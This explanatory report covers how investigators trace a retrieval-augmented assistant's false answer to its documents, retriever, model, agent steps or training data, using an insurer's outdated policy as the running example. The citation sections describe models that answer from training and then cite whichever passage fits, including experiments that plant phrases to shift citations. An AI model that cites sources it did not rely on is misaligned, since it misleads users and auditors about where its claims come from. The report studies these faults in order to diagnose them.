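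A match rate also depends on which faults the testers plant. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted faults in a system that searches several times before it answers, then let it continue. One diagnostic method looked for the first search whose documents did not contain enough of the correct answer. It identified the faulty search in 91% of failures when the fault was in the first search, but never when it was in the second or third, because it attributed 96% of all failures to the first search. When the researchers altered a fact in the second search's documents, a language-model judge identified that search in 49% of failures. Repairing one search at a time identified it in 59%, a difference that was not statistically significant. All these methods were given the correct answer, which an investigator may not have.

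The rule also has no category for a false document. Suppose the retriever passes both policies to the model, with the 2023 version first, and the model gives only the false answer about cover. Context recall is adequate because the retrieved text includes the exclusion, and faithfulness is high because the 2023 policy supports the answer. The rule sends the case to a person but suggests that the reference answer or the judge is wrong, when both are right and the fault is an outdated policy in the index. The person would find this only by checking whether the passage was true.

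When retrieval fails, the model is also at fault, because it should have declined to answer without the evidence it needed. Leung and colleagues classify this failure to decline as a generation error, but the triage rule would record only the missing evidence.

A retriever can also score well on context recall and still contribute to wrong answers. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that fetching more passages made it more likely that the right one was included, but that answers got worse beyond a moderate number. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) traced the flow of information inside models that had received both useful and distracting passages. When the models answered wrongly, they tended to rely on text that matched the question only superficially. If a retriever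 returned the exclusion among many irrelevant pages, its context recall would be adequate, and applying the rule would direct attention to the model. *A Systems-Level Analysis* also distinguishes a third failure, in which the retriever finds the evidence but the software leaves it out of the text sent to the model.

The diagnosis can depend on how much of the needed evidence the retriever must find to pass. *RAGExplorer* (2026), a tool that applies a similar series of checks, sets this threshold at 70%, because systems can often answer correctly from part of the evidence. A retriever that finds three of the four facts needed passes at 70% but would fail at 100%. When different companies supply the retriever and the model, they should agree on the threshold before anyone calculates the score.

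*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise method for systems made of several AI agents. It compares each agent's output only with what that agent received, so an agent isn't blamed for an error it inherited. In Nvidia's AI-Q, which writes long research reports, the method traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the agent that assembles them. About 31% of that agent's errors were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source. The method needs a log of every agent's input, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' on only 76% of 50 sentences.

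### Citations attached afterwards

A passage can support a claim without being its source. A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite whichever passage fits, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may still cite a document for that fact. The answer and the citation look the same whether or not the model used the document. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This is a stricter test than the faithfulness score, which measures only support.

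To look for post-rationalisation, they tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone gave the model no good reason to cite that document. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 57% of the time when it had considered that document relevant but not cited it, 55% when it had cited it for something else, and 12% when the document was random.

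Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available.

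When the phrase was planted in a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved in 9–15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control also suggests that the earlier figure of 55% may be weak evidence about the effect of planting, because a document that the model already cites for something else will often appear among the citations anyway. Existing citations don't explain the fall from 57%, because uncited passages had a control rate of zero. The differences in model, choice of words and scoring method are more likely reasons.

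Khan and Bhuyan point out another possible reading of their results. Once they had added the words, the altered passage did contain the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages may have been following instructions when it cited that one. They did not check the cases by hand to see which reading fits. Either way, the citation showed where the words could be found, but not where the answer came from. Three versions of the same model that had been trained to give correct answers showed no detectable improvement, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions.

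Uncited passages can also affect an answer. In a worked example from *ProvenAI* (2026), an answer cited exactly the two documents it should have. Removing one of them had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same risk in legal work, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on.

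The link to the 2023 policy therefore doesn't prove that the index caused the insurer's false answer. Many home policies cover burst pipes, so the model may have learned that in training and cited the 2023 page because it matched the answer. In that case, deleting the page would remove the citation but might leave the false answer. The insurer can test this by rerunning the question without the page.

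## Replacing one part at a time to find the cause

Rerunning the question without the 2023 page is an example of ablation. The investigator removes or replaces one component, keeps everything else the same, and reruns the system to see whether the error persists. If the false statement disappears, the component was a but-for cause, meaning the assistant would not have made the statement without it. Answers vary by chance, so the investigator needs to run the system many times with and without the change and compare how often the false claim appears.

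### Seven tests, in order of cost

The easiest test is to delete one passage from the saved prompt and run the model again, which requires neither the index nor the retriever. If the false claim becomes rare, the passage was a but-for cause. This test doesn't show why the passage was in the index, why the retriever ranked it first, or whether a better model would have detected that it was out of date. Any deletion also shortens the prompt, so the investigator should delete an irrelevant passage in some runs for comparison. Deleting the page from the index is a slightly different test, because the retriever then sends the next-ranked page in its place, and that page may itself change the answer.

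An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The passage may have had no effect, or another passage may say the same thing. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for such copies in long documents. In one set of questions, 19.5% relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as its source. When a copy was present, 41–56% of correct answers, depending on the model, stayed correct when the researchers hid the marked location but not when they hid every copy. That range comes from only 25 to 32 answers per model, but the problem is likely to affect insurers, whose leaflets and summaries repeat what their policies say. Removing every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, not which copy the model read.

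Changing a value in the passage can be more informative than deleting the passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a figure or date throughout the retrieved text with a false one and asked the question again. Suppose the investigator changes the limit in the saved 2023 page from $5,000 to $6,000. If the assistant now answers $6,000, it took the figure from the page. If it still answers $5,000, it probably took the figure from its training. In the paper's tests of six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that gave a clear result kept the original value.

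An investigator should choose a plausible false value, because the size of the change affects the result. One model kept the original date 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved them by more than a century. The investigator should also change every occurrence of the value, since leaving the true one in page titles roughly doubled the measured rates in an earlier version of the experiment. The largest model often reported the altered value with a warning that the source looked wrong, so someone should read the answers as well as search them for the figure. The result applies only to the value that changed, because the assistant could have taken the limit from the 2023 page and the promise of cover from somewhere else.

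Supplying the correct passage takes a little more work, because someone has to find it. If the investigator adds the 2026 exclusion to the prompt and the assistant then answers correctly, the missing text was a but-for cause. The test doesn't show where the system lost the text. The index may not have held the exclusion, the retriever may have ranked it too low, or the software that assembles the prompt may have cut it to save space. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined questions for which the retriever had found every paragraph needed. In 27% of them, the text that the model received no longer contained the answer. If the insurer's assistant gives the false answer even with the exclusion in the prompt, the investigator should look at the model and its instructions.

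Removing all the passages shows whether the model can make the false statement without any document, but not whether it did so in the original answer. Abbas and colleagues identified 220 claims that one model could produce unaided, but when the documents gave a different value, the model followed the documents for 191 of them. If the false statement disappears, the documents may have caused it, or the assistant may have declined to answer because it was instructed to answer only from documents. If the statement persists, finding out where the model learned it requires examining its training data, which the insurer does not have.

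Swapping the retriever takes more work, because it requires running a different search method over the saved index. A fall in the error rate shows that the choice of passages contributed. The investigator should keep the passages that each retriever returned, since the new one may have helped by finding the 2026 policy, dropping the 2023 policy or sending fewer pages. A fall doesn't prove that the original retriever was defective, because a good enough replacement can make up for an index that should never have held the old policy.

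The insurer may need access to another developer's product to swap the model. If the passages and instructions stay the same, the test shows whether a different model would have made the same statement. It doesn't explain any difference, which could come from training, default settings or how each model responds to the insurer's instructions. Staff have usually adjusted those instructions to suit the original model, so the replacement may perform worse than it would in a product built around it.

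The last test applies only if someone had disabled a check, such as a filter that blocks answers based on superseded documents. Restoring the check usually takes the most resources of any test because it means running the whole product, perhaps with old software. If the error rate falls, the filter would have stopped some false answers from reaching customers, but this doesn't explain why the assistant wrote them. The investigator should also count the correct answers that the filter blocks, since a filter that blocked everything would reduce the error rate to zero.

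### Why the insurer's tests don't identify a single cause

Suppose the insurer runs 200 trials of each configuration. The false-answer rate is 0.90 for the system as deployed. It falls to 0.10 with the old policy removed from the index, to 0.30 with a better retriever, and to 0.50 with another model. The 95% margin of error on each rate is at most about 0.07, so chance doesn't explain any of these falls.

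Each repair reduces false answers, so each component has some claim to be the cause. Removing the old policy prevents 89% of the false answers ((0.90 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90), the better retriever prevents 67%, and the other model prevents 44%. These percentages add up to 200%, so they can't be shares of the blame. They overlap because the false answer usually required several faults at once, and correcting any one of them was often enough to prevent it.

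The conclusion then depends on which repair the investigator tries first. Someone who first swaps the model sees the rate fall by 0.40 and may report that the model was at fault, while someone who first fixes the index sees it fall by 0.80 and may stop there. Once the old policy is removed from the index, no change to the retriever or the model can lower the rate by more than 0.10, so both will look unimportant. The insurer therefore has a reason to start with the developer's model, and the developer with the insurer's index. Dividing the cause fairly requires testing the repairs in combination as well.

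The figures also depend on which replacements are used. If the insurer had tried a stronger model and the rate had fallen to 0.20, the original model would look worse even though it hadn't changed. The parties should agree on the replacements before anyone runs the tests. A sensible standard would be a component that a competent company could have used at the time, because most products would fail a comparison with the best retriever available.

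### Many random removals

An assistant may receive a hundred sentences of retrieved text, and testing them one by one takes a hundred runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a cheaper way. They divide the text into sentences and create random versions of it, in each of which every sentence has an even chance of staying or going. For each version, they calculate the probability that the model would produce the original answer. The model doesn't have to write a new one. They then fit a simple equation to the results:

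log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here p is the probability of the original answer, b is a constant, and v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is included and 0 if it is removed. The weight w₁ is the first sentence's score. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which, unlike a probability, can take any value. If including one sentence from the 2023 policy raised the probability of the false answer from 0.10 to 0.90, the log-odds would rise from about −2.2 to 2.2, giving that sentence a weight of about 4.4.

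An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting procedure (LASSO) tends to set most weights to zero. The method therefore needs few runs. In one example, 32 random versions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a text, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

The method is useful to an investigator mainly because it looks for text that led to the answer, whether or not the text supports it. If the model misread a clause, a citation check would find no support anywhere, but ContextCite could still identify the clause. The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) further reduces the computation needed for each new case by learning from many examples how removals affect a model. That would suit a company that monitors thousands of answers, though in a dispute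 over one answer, a few dozen runs take little computation anyway.

Later work has shown that low scores are unreliable, partly because pages can repeat each other. The equation adds up separate effects, but if two pages make the same promise, removing either one changes little. Yuan and colleagues found that removal-based scoring splits the credit between copies, so each copy can look less important than the fact they share.

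Facts that the model already knows cause a similar problem. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested ContextCite and three related methods on models before and after they were trained on some of the relevant material. The passages were as helpful as before, but the methods ranked them differently. Agreement between the rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When the scores were adapted to identify which passages the models had trained on, they were correct at most 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

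Abbas and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They used their altered-value test to establish which answers came from memory, then tested whether ContextCite's scores could identify those answers. ContextCite scored 0.507 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They explain that deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, while altering a value forces the model to choose between two. Comparing each model's predictions for the disputed figure with and without the documents worked better, averaging 0.79 across the six models. Even so, most of the resulting warnings would have been false alarms, because few answers came from memory.

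A high score is therefore good evidence that a passage contributed, but a passage with a low score may have contributed too. ContextCite can also be hard to apply because it needs the model's probabilities, and Abbas and colleagues note that leading closed models do not expose the ones their own method requires. An insurer without access to the probabilities could instead run each version repeatedly and count the false answers, but this would be much more expensive.

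### Tracing influence inside the model

Removal tests show how a model's answer changes with its input, but not how the model gets from the input to the answer. An attribution graph maps influence inside the model. Its points represent words, or pieces of words, at different stages of processing, and its arrows show how strongly one point affects another.

Guo and colleagues built such graphs for RAG answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between words, and a second part processes each word separately. The researchers replaced that second part with an approximate copy made of units that are easier to interpret, and they fixed attention at its values from the original run. With attention fixed, the separate influences add up, so the researchers could calculate how much each word contributed to the answer.

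For each of three question sets, the study compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. In correct answers, information typically passed through longer, less fragmented chains than in incorrect ones, with more connections between words and less dependence on a few of them. Correct answers also relied more on the model's middle layers and less on its early layers. Qwen-3 8B, a model of similar size, showed the same structural differences.

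The researchers then studied 667 questions whose documents mixed useful and distracting passages. The model's early layers put more weight on links among the question's words when it answered correctly, and more on links directly from the question to answer words in the documents when it answered wrongly. This suggests that when the model was wrong, it was matching text before it had interpreted the question.

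To test that idea, Guo and colleagues changed the attention while the model was running. In the early layers, they strengthened the links within the question and halved the attention paid to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the links from the question to the answer being generated. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This modest gain is some evidence that the pattern contributes to errors rather than just accompanying them. They also trained a classifier to predict from a graph whether the answer was correct, and it was on average 11.53% more accurate than the model's own judgement of its answer.

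None of this would settle the insurer's dispute. The graphs describe how wrong answers differ from correct ones on average, and a shallow graph for one answer wouldn't identify what went wrong. Because a graph holds the model's attention fixed, it could show that the 2023 policy influenced the answer but not why the model favoured it over the 2026 policy. Building a graph also requires the model's weights, which only the developer has if the insurer buys a closed model.

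### Systems that search several times

Some assistants search repeatedly, using the results of one search to write the next query. An insurance assistant might first look up which version of the policy applies to the customer and then search that version for burst pipes. If the first search wrongly returns the 2023 version, the second can find the wrong clause even when it works correctly.

In their fault-planting experiments, Pothuru and colleagues tested whether diagnostic methods could trace such errors to their origin. When the final answer was wrong, each method had to name the step where the researchers had planted the fault.

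To answer one question, the agent had to name the president of a country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Satyo Husodo's birth country. In the original run, the agent found in its first search that Husodo was born in Indonesia, in its second that the other country was East Timor, and in its third that East Timor's president was Francisco Guterres. The researchers then replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search. The agent continued and ended by saying it had no name for the president.

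They compared four methods:

- Coverage checks each step's documents for the words of the correct final answer and names the earliest step that has too few.
- A language-model judge reads the record of the run and names the earliest step where the agent went wrong.
- Repair with the other steps held fixed reruns one search on clean documents, leaves the later searches as they were, and asks for a new answer.
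- Repair and rerun also corrects one search, but then lets the agent redo everything after it.

Both repair methods start at step 1 and stop at the first repair that produces a correct answer. In the East Timor case, only repair with the other steps held fixed attributed the error to step 2. Coverage and repair-and-rerun both attributed it to step 1, and the judge attributed it to step 3.

The table gives the share of failures in which each method named the right step after the researchers had planted a wrong fact.

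| Method | Fault at step 1 (91 failures) | Fault at step 2 (51 failures) | Fault at step 3 (35 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Language-model judge | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Repair, other steps held fixed | 0.88 | 0.59 | Not tested |
| Repair and rerun | 0.92 | 0.14 | Not tested |

Coverage scored perfectly on faults at step 1 and failed completely on later ones because the early searches in a chain rarely return the final answer. In the example, the first search should find Indonesia, not Francisco Guterres, so it fails the coverage check even when it works as intended. Coverage therefore flags step 1 almost regardless of where the fault lies.

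The same bias explains the 91% reported earlier for coverage at step 1. That figure came from a separate experiment with more obvious faults, such as empty or irrelevant search results. A rule that always named step 1 would have scored 100% on those failures. The judge and the method of repairing one step while holding the others fixed found only 25–48% of the faults at later steps.

Repair and rerun did well at step 1 but fell to 0.14 at step 2, probably because it corrects step 1 first and then lets the agent search again. The second search now uses clean documents, so the planted error disappears and the method blames step 1. Pothuru and colleagues acknowledge that starting from the beginning may favour early steps and that clean documents let the agent recover, but they did not test this explanation directly. The insurer faces the same difficulty when it tries one repair before another.

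Holding the other steps fixed has a different weakness, because it can miss the step that caused the error. If step 1 caused the error but steps 2 and 3 repeat it, correcting step 1 alone won't change the answer, while correcting step 3 might. This method's lead over the judge at step 2 also rests on few cases, since the method alone was right in 11 cases and the judge alone in 6.

These results are probably optimistic for a real investigation. The methods were given the correct answer, which the insurer has from the 2026 policy, but in many disputes the parties also disagree about what is true. The researchers also excluded runs in which the agent recovered, which it did after about 70% of the wrong facts at steps 1 and 2 and 27% at step 3. The two repair methods could try only two steps, so they never reached step 3.

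### Errors in teams of agents

Products that divide a task among several AI agents raise the same question, but more agents and steps could be at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 such systems in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the best score for identifying the right step was 14.2%.

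Newer models do better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a method using Opus 5 named the right step in 55.20% of failures from automatically generated teams, without being told the correct answer. On a hand-designed system, where records run to as many as 130 steps, it named the right step in 29.31% of failures. An investigator could use such a method to decide where to look first, but it would be wrong too often to decide who pays.

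The experts also found the task difficult. They spent about 84 hours on it and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels. One reason is that a failed run can contain several mistakes, and correcting any one of them would have saved it. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest of these by convention, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does the same. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead chooses the earliest step after which failure was inevitable.

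The two rules can blame different companies. Suppose a vendor's search agent fetches the 2023 policy, and the insurer's own checking agent then approves the false answer. Correcting either step would have prevented the error, so the first rule blames the vendor's agent, which acted first. The second rule blames the insurer's agent, because the error became inevitable only when that agent approved the answer. Both rules fit the facts, so a contract that makes "the party whose component caused the error" pay would need to specify which one applies.

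A fixed guess can also score well on these benchmarks, as coverage did at step 1. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on the data they examined. In most of the failures, the agent had stopped before finishing, and the labelling rule put the error at that point. The researchers could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. Anyone offering a diagnostic tool as evidence should therefore report how much it improves on the best fixed guess.

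Inserting errors deliberately avoids arguments about how to label the cause of a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), a benchmark called Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures, each of which was made by inserting an error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. But like the simulated errors used to test the triage rule, these failures all have a known cause, and real failures may not have one.

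Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, judge a diagnosis by whether it leads to a working repair. They restore the system to just before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action and subtract that success rate from the first. Without this control, a diagnosis would get credit for runs that would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also reruns steps, but has the agent choose its action again and measures how the outcomes change.

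Canale and Soulis gave 13 current models 62 failures to repair from a simulated retailer's back office. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis caution that an effective repair need not correct the earliest cause, because a late correction can rescue a run that went wrong much earlier.

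The insurer needs the same kind of control when it tests a new retriever. It should also run the old retriever in the test environment, because moving to that environment may change the answers. If the false-answer rate drops to 0.30 with either retriever, the new one did not cause the drop.

Canale and Soulis could also confirm that every recorded result came back identical before they changed anything, because their simulated back office has no randomness. Real systems often have some, and some systems depend on information missing from the logs. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore separates deciding which reconstructed runs are good enough to analyse from the diagnosis itself. Before anyone tries a repair, the insurer could reasonably require at least that the restored assistant retrieve the original passages in the original order and give the false answer about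 90% of the time.

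## Tracing the statement to training data

The assistant may still promise cover for burst pipes after the insurer has removed every passage from the prompt. If the model learned the claim from inaccurate articles a data supplier sold to the developer, the developer may want the supplier to share the cost. Someone then has to find the training text behind the answer. Researchers call this training data attribution, the task of estimating which training examples made a model produce a given output.

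The ideal test is to remove one example from the training data, retrain the model from scratch, and check whether it still makes the false statement. This leave-one-out test needs a separate training run for every example. If each run took a day, testing five million sentences would take about 13,700 years, and developers train commercial models on far more text. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe the test as requiring too much computation to be practical even for small models.

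Even with unlimited computing power, the result would be hard to interpret. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same text produce slightly different models, and that difference can hide the effect of one sentence. Copies can also hide a source's effect, as they do in a prompt, because removing one of a hundred articles that make the same false claim changes almost nothing. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on the effects of randomness and of groups of examples.

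### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how leaving out a training example would change a model, without retraining it. It starts from the trained model and calculates how the weights would shift if one example counted for slightly less. Koh and Liang brought the idea from statistics to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger and colleagues derive the formula as follows.

Let θ stand for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its loss on a text z, which is high when the model gives that text a low probability. Training looks for the weights θ* that make the average loss over all n training examples as low as possible. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε. Training would instead minimise

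(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where Σ adds up the losses on all n examples. If ε is 0, nothing changes. If ε is −1/n, the contribution of z cancels out, which is the same as removing it.

At the lowest point, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. The gradient, written ∇, is a list of these slopes, one for each weight. The best weights therefore satisfy

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

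When ε moves away from 0, the weights have to move as well to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 shows how fast they move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, a table that measures the curvature of the average training loss by showing how the loss's slopes change as each weight changes.

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on the false statement, q, gives the effect on that statement. Setting ε to −1/n then gives the effect of removing z:

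change in L(q) when z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The query gradient, ∇L(q, θ*), shows which weights the false statement depends on. The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ*), shows which way the example pulls the weights. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for how firmly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place. Removing one example moves them less where the curvature is steep than where it is shallow. The raised T means to multiply two lists entry by entry and add the results. A positive total means that removing the example would make the false statement less probable, so the example supported it. A negative total means the opposite.

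For example, suppose a model with a single weight has to learn how many days customers have to report damage, and 80 of its 100 training documents give 30 days while 20 give 60. The loss on each document is half the squared difference between the weight and the document's number, so the curvature is 1 and the trained weight is the average, 36. The false statement is "60 days", and its gradient is 36 − 60 = −24. A document that gives 60 has the same gradient, so removing it should raise the loss on the false statement by (−24 × −24) ÷ 100 = 5.76. Retraining on the other 99 documents raises it by 5.85. A document that gives 30 has a gradient of 36 − 30 = 6, so removing it should change the loss on the false statement by (−24 × 6) ÷ 100 = −1.44, and retraining changes it by −1.45.

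The formula works here because the loss curve is a smooth bowl and training reaches the bottom. But Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the loss surfaces of large networks often have flat directions, in which case H has no inverse, or directions that curve downwards, and that developers rarely train these networks to a minimum. The usual remedies make H invertible but change what the formula estimates, so the result no longer matches leave-one-out retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an influence score as a measure of how the trained model responds when a sentence gets more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what retraining would do. This makes the score weaker evidence of but-for causation.

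### Approximations and text searches

The full Hessian is also too large to calculate. Even for a small model with 100 million weights, it would have 10 quadrillion entries. Practical methods compress each gradient into a much shorter list and replace the Hessian with something easier to compute. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three such methods.

GradSim, short for gradient similarity, leaves out the curvature and measures whether the training gradient and the query gradient point the same way. It takes by far the least computation. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients and gives less weight to directions that would otherwise dominate the scores for every query. K-FAC approximates the curvature of each network layer separately by combining two small tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing how the loss responds to its outputs. In theory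 it is the most faithful of the three, but it takes the most computation.

Ignoring curvature can change which document looks responsible. Suppose a model has two weights and the query gradient is (2, 1). Document A has the gradient (1, 3) and document B has (3, −1). GradSim scores A at 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 and B at 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, a tie. But if the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, correcting for it divides the first product by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so A scores 3.5 and B scores 0.5.

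BM25, a standard text search formula, avoids all this mathematics. It ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents for every model trained on the same text. Even so, Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues in which BM25 was more reliable than TrackStar at finding training text that stated a fact. This may not count heavily against TrackStar, because the text that states a fact most clearly need not be the text the model learned it from.

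Exact-match tracing is stricter. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training text. It works for the institute's own OLMo models because the institute publishes their training data. A long, unusual match is good evidence that the model had access to those words. A match for "your policy covers burst pipes" would be very weak evidence, since many pages probably contain that phrase. A paraphrase of the false claim would not match at all. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) observe in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* that methods based on shared words assume that overlap is a useful guide to the model's behaviour.

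### A test in which the source is known

Attribution methods are hard to check on a commercial model because nobody knows which text it learned a given fact from. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own models with and without the relevant sentences.

The researchers used GPT-2, a small and old design, and trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the experiments on facts, they used a 5.6-billion-token sample of Common Corpus, which contains public-domain and openly licensed text, and a 4.8-billion-token copy of Wikipedia. The facts came from BEAR, a set of 7,731 relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The researchers counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer above every alternative in three wordings. They kept the facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times,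 which left 601 for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

For each of these facts that a model had learned, they removed every sentence that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named only one of them, unless that name had 30,000 or more mentions, because deleting every reference to France, for example, would have distorted the corpus. Then they trained a second model on what remained.

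Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points on Common Corpus, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points on Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%. These drops are net of gains. The second models missed 52 and 261 facts that the first models had got right, roughly 46% and 40% of the first models' correct answers, but they also corrected some of the first models' errors. For instance, with the sentences about Warsaw removed, a second model could correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic where the first had got it wrong. Still, the second models got more than half of the first models' correct answers right without the sentences that should have taught them.

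The researchers tested the attribution methods only on the lost facts, because these had been shown to depend on the missing sentences. Each method searched five million ordinary sentences plus the sentences that supported the fact, and returned the ten it ranked as most influential. At most 35% of the returned sentences on Common Corpus, and 26% on Wikipedia, named both entities and so could have stated the fact. An investigator who read all ten would usually find at least six that did not contain the fact.

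Most of the other sentences had some connection to the fact. When K-FAC ranked the sentences for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, a typical result might mention Paris and nothing else relevant. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to a step that rescales all gradients to the same length, which makes a single name count for more in a very short text. A few results contained only the relation, such as "capital of", with a different country or none.

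The methods did better on grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the same construction, although for reflexives such as "himself" at most 30% did. Of these methods, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns tested, TrackStar did best on facts with K-FAC close behind, and GradSim was always the weakest. BM25 text search matched or beat K-FAC on two of the grammatical patterns but did worse on facts. Its result on facts is weak evidence against text search, because the main test ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for a right and a wrong answer. When the two answers differ only in one word, such as "France" or "Germany", BM25 just searches for that word. It improved substantially when the ranking used only the right answer.

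These models are tiny by current standards, and each configuration was trained only once, although influence scores vary between runs. The filters may also have missed sentences that referred to an entity unusually. Larger models might do better, since earlier studies suggest that influence functions pick up more abstract patterns as models grow. But one of those studies, by Ruis and colleagues, used models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified data could lead to "unwarranted blame".

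### How far the scores match each other and retraining

Two experts could apply reasonable methods to the same answer and trace it to different training documents. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models (models given further training on a smaller dataset). The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's measure of similarity in meaning, and shared words. Document rankings agreed moderately well within a family but poorly across families, where agreement depended on the task but was stable from one model to another. Methods from different families agreed more when comparing the influence of two documents than when ranking the whole collection. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the families measure different kinds of influence. An investigator using a gradient method must also choose whether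 to list the documents that most helped the model towards an answer or those with the largest effect in either direction.

Retraining a model without the high-scoring text is the way to test whether the scores reflect real influence, and Dai and colleagues provide the most encouraging evidence that they do. They trained five small models on Wikipedia text and calculated which sentences most influenced each of 15 grammatical patterns. Then they set aside the sentences that contained the pattern, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained again. For every pattern and in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 reduced accuracy less than removing the most influential ones.

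So a sentence can be influential without containing what the model learned, and the single-entity sentences in the GPT-2 experiment may not all have been mistakes. In Dai and colleagues' rankings, at most 34.1% of the top 60,000 sentences contained the pattern. But the result concerns grammar and the combined effect of those 60,000 sentences, which were about 2.5% of the training text. It doesn't show that the top-ranked sentence alone made any difference.

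Trajectory-based methods try to avoid the assumption that training reached a minimum. They follow the recorded training run step by step and estimate how skipping one example at one step would have changed the rest of the run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with real reruns. The largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Existing formulas assume the simpler SGD, but developers almost always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight.

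Correcting the formula for AdamW raised the correlation between estimated and true effects, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. For a GPT-2 model, it rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, a somewhat larger model, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. The remaining error grew with the size of each training step and the number of steps after the example. Articles used early in a long training run, such as a commercial model's, are therefore the hardest to assess.

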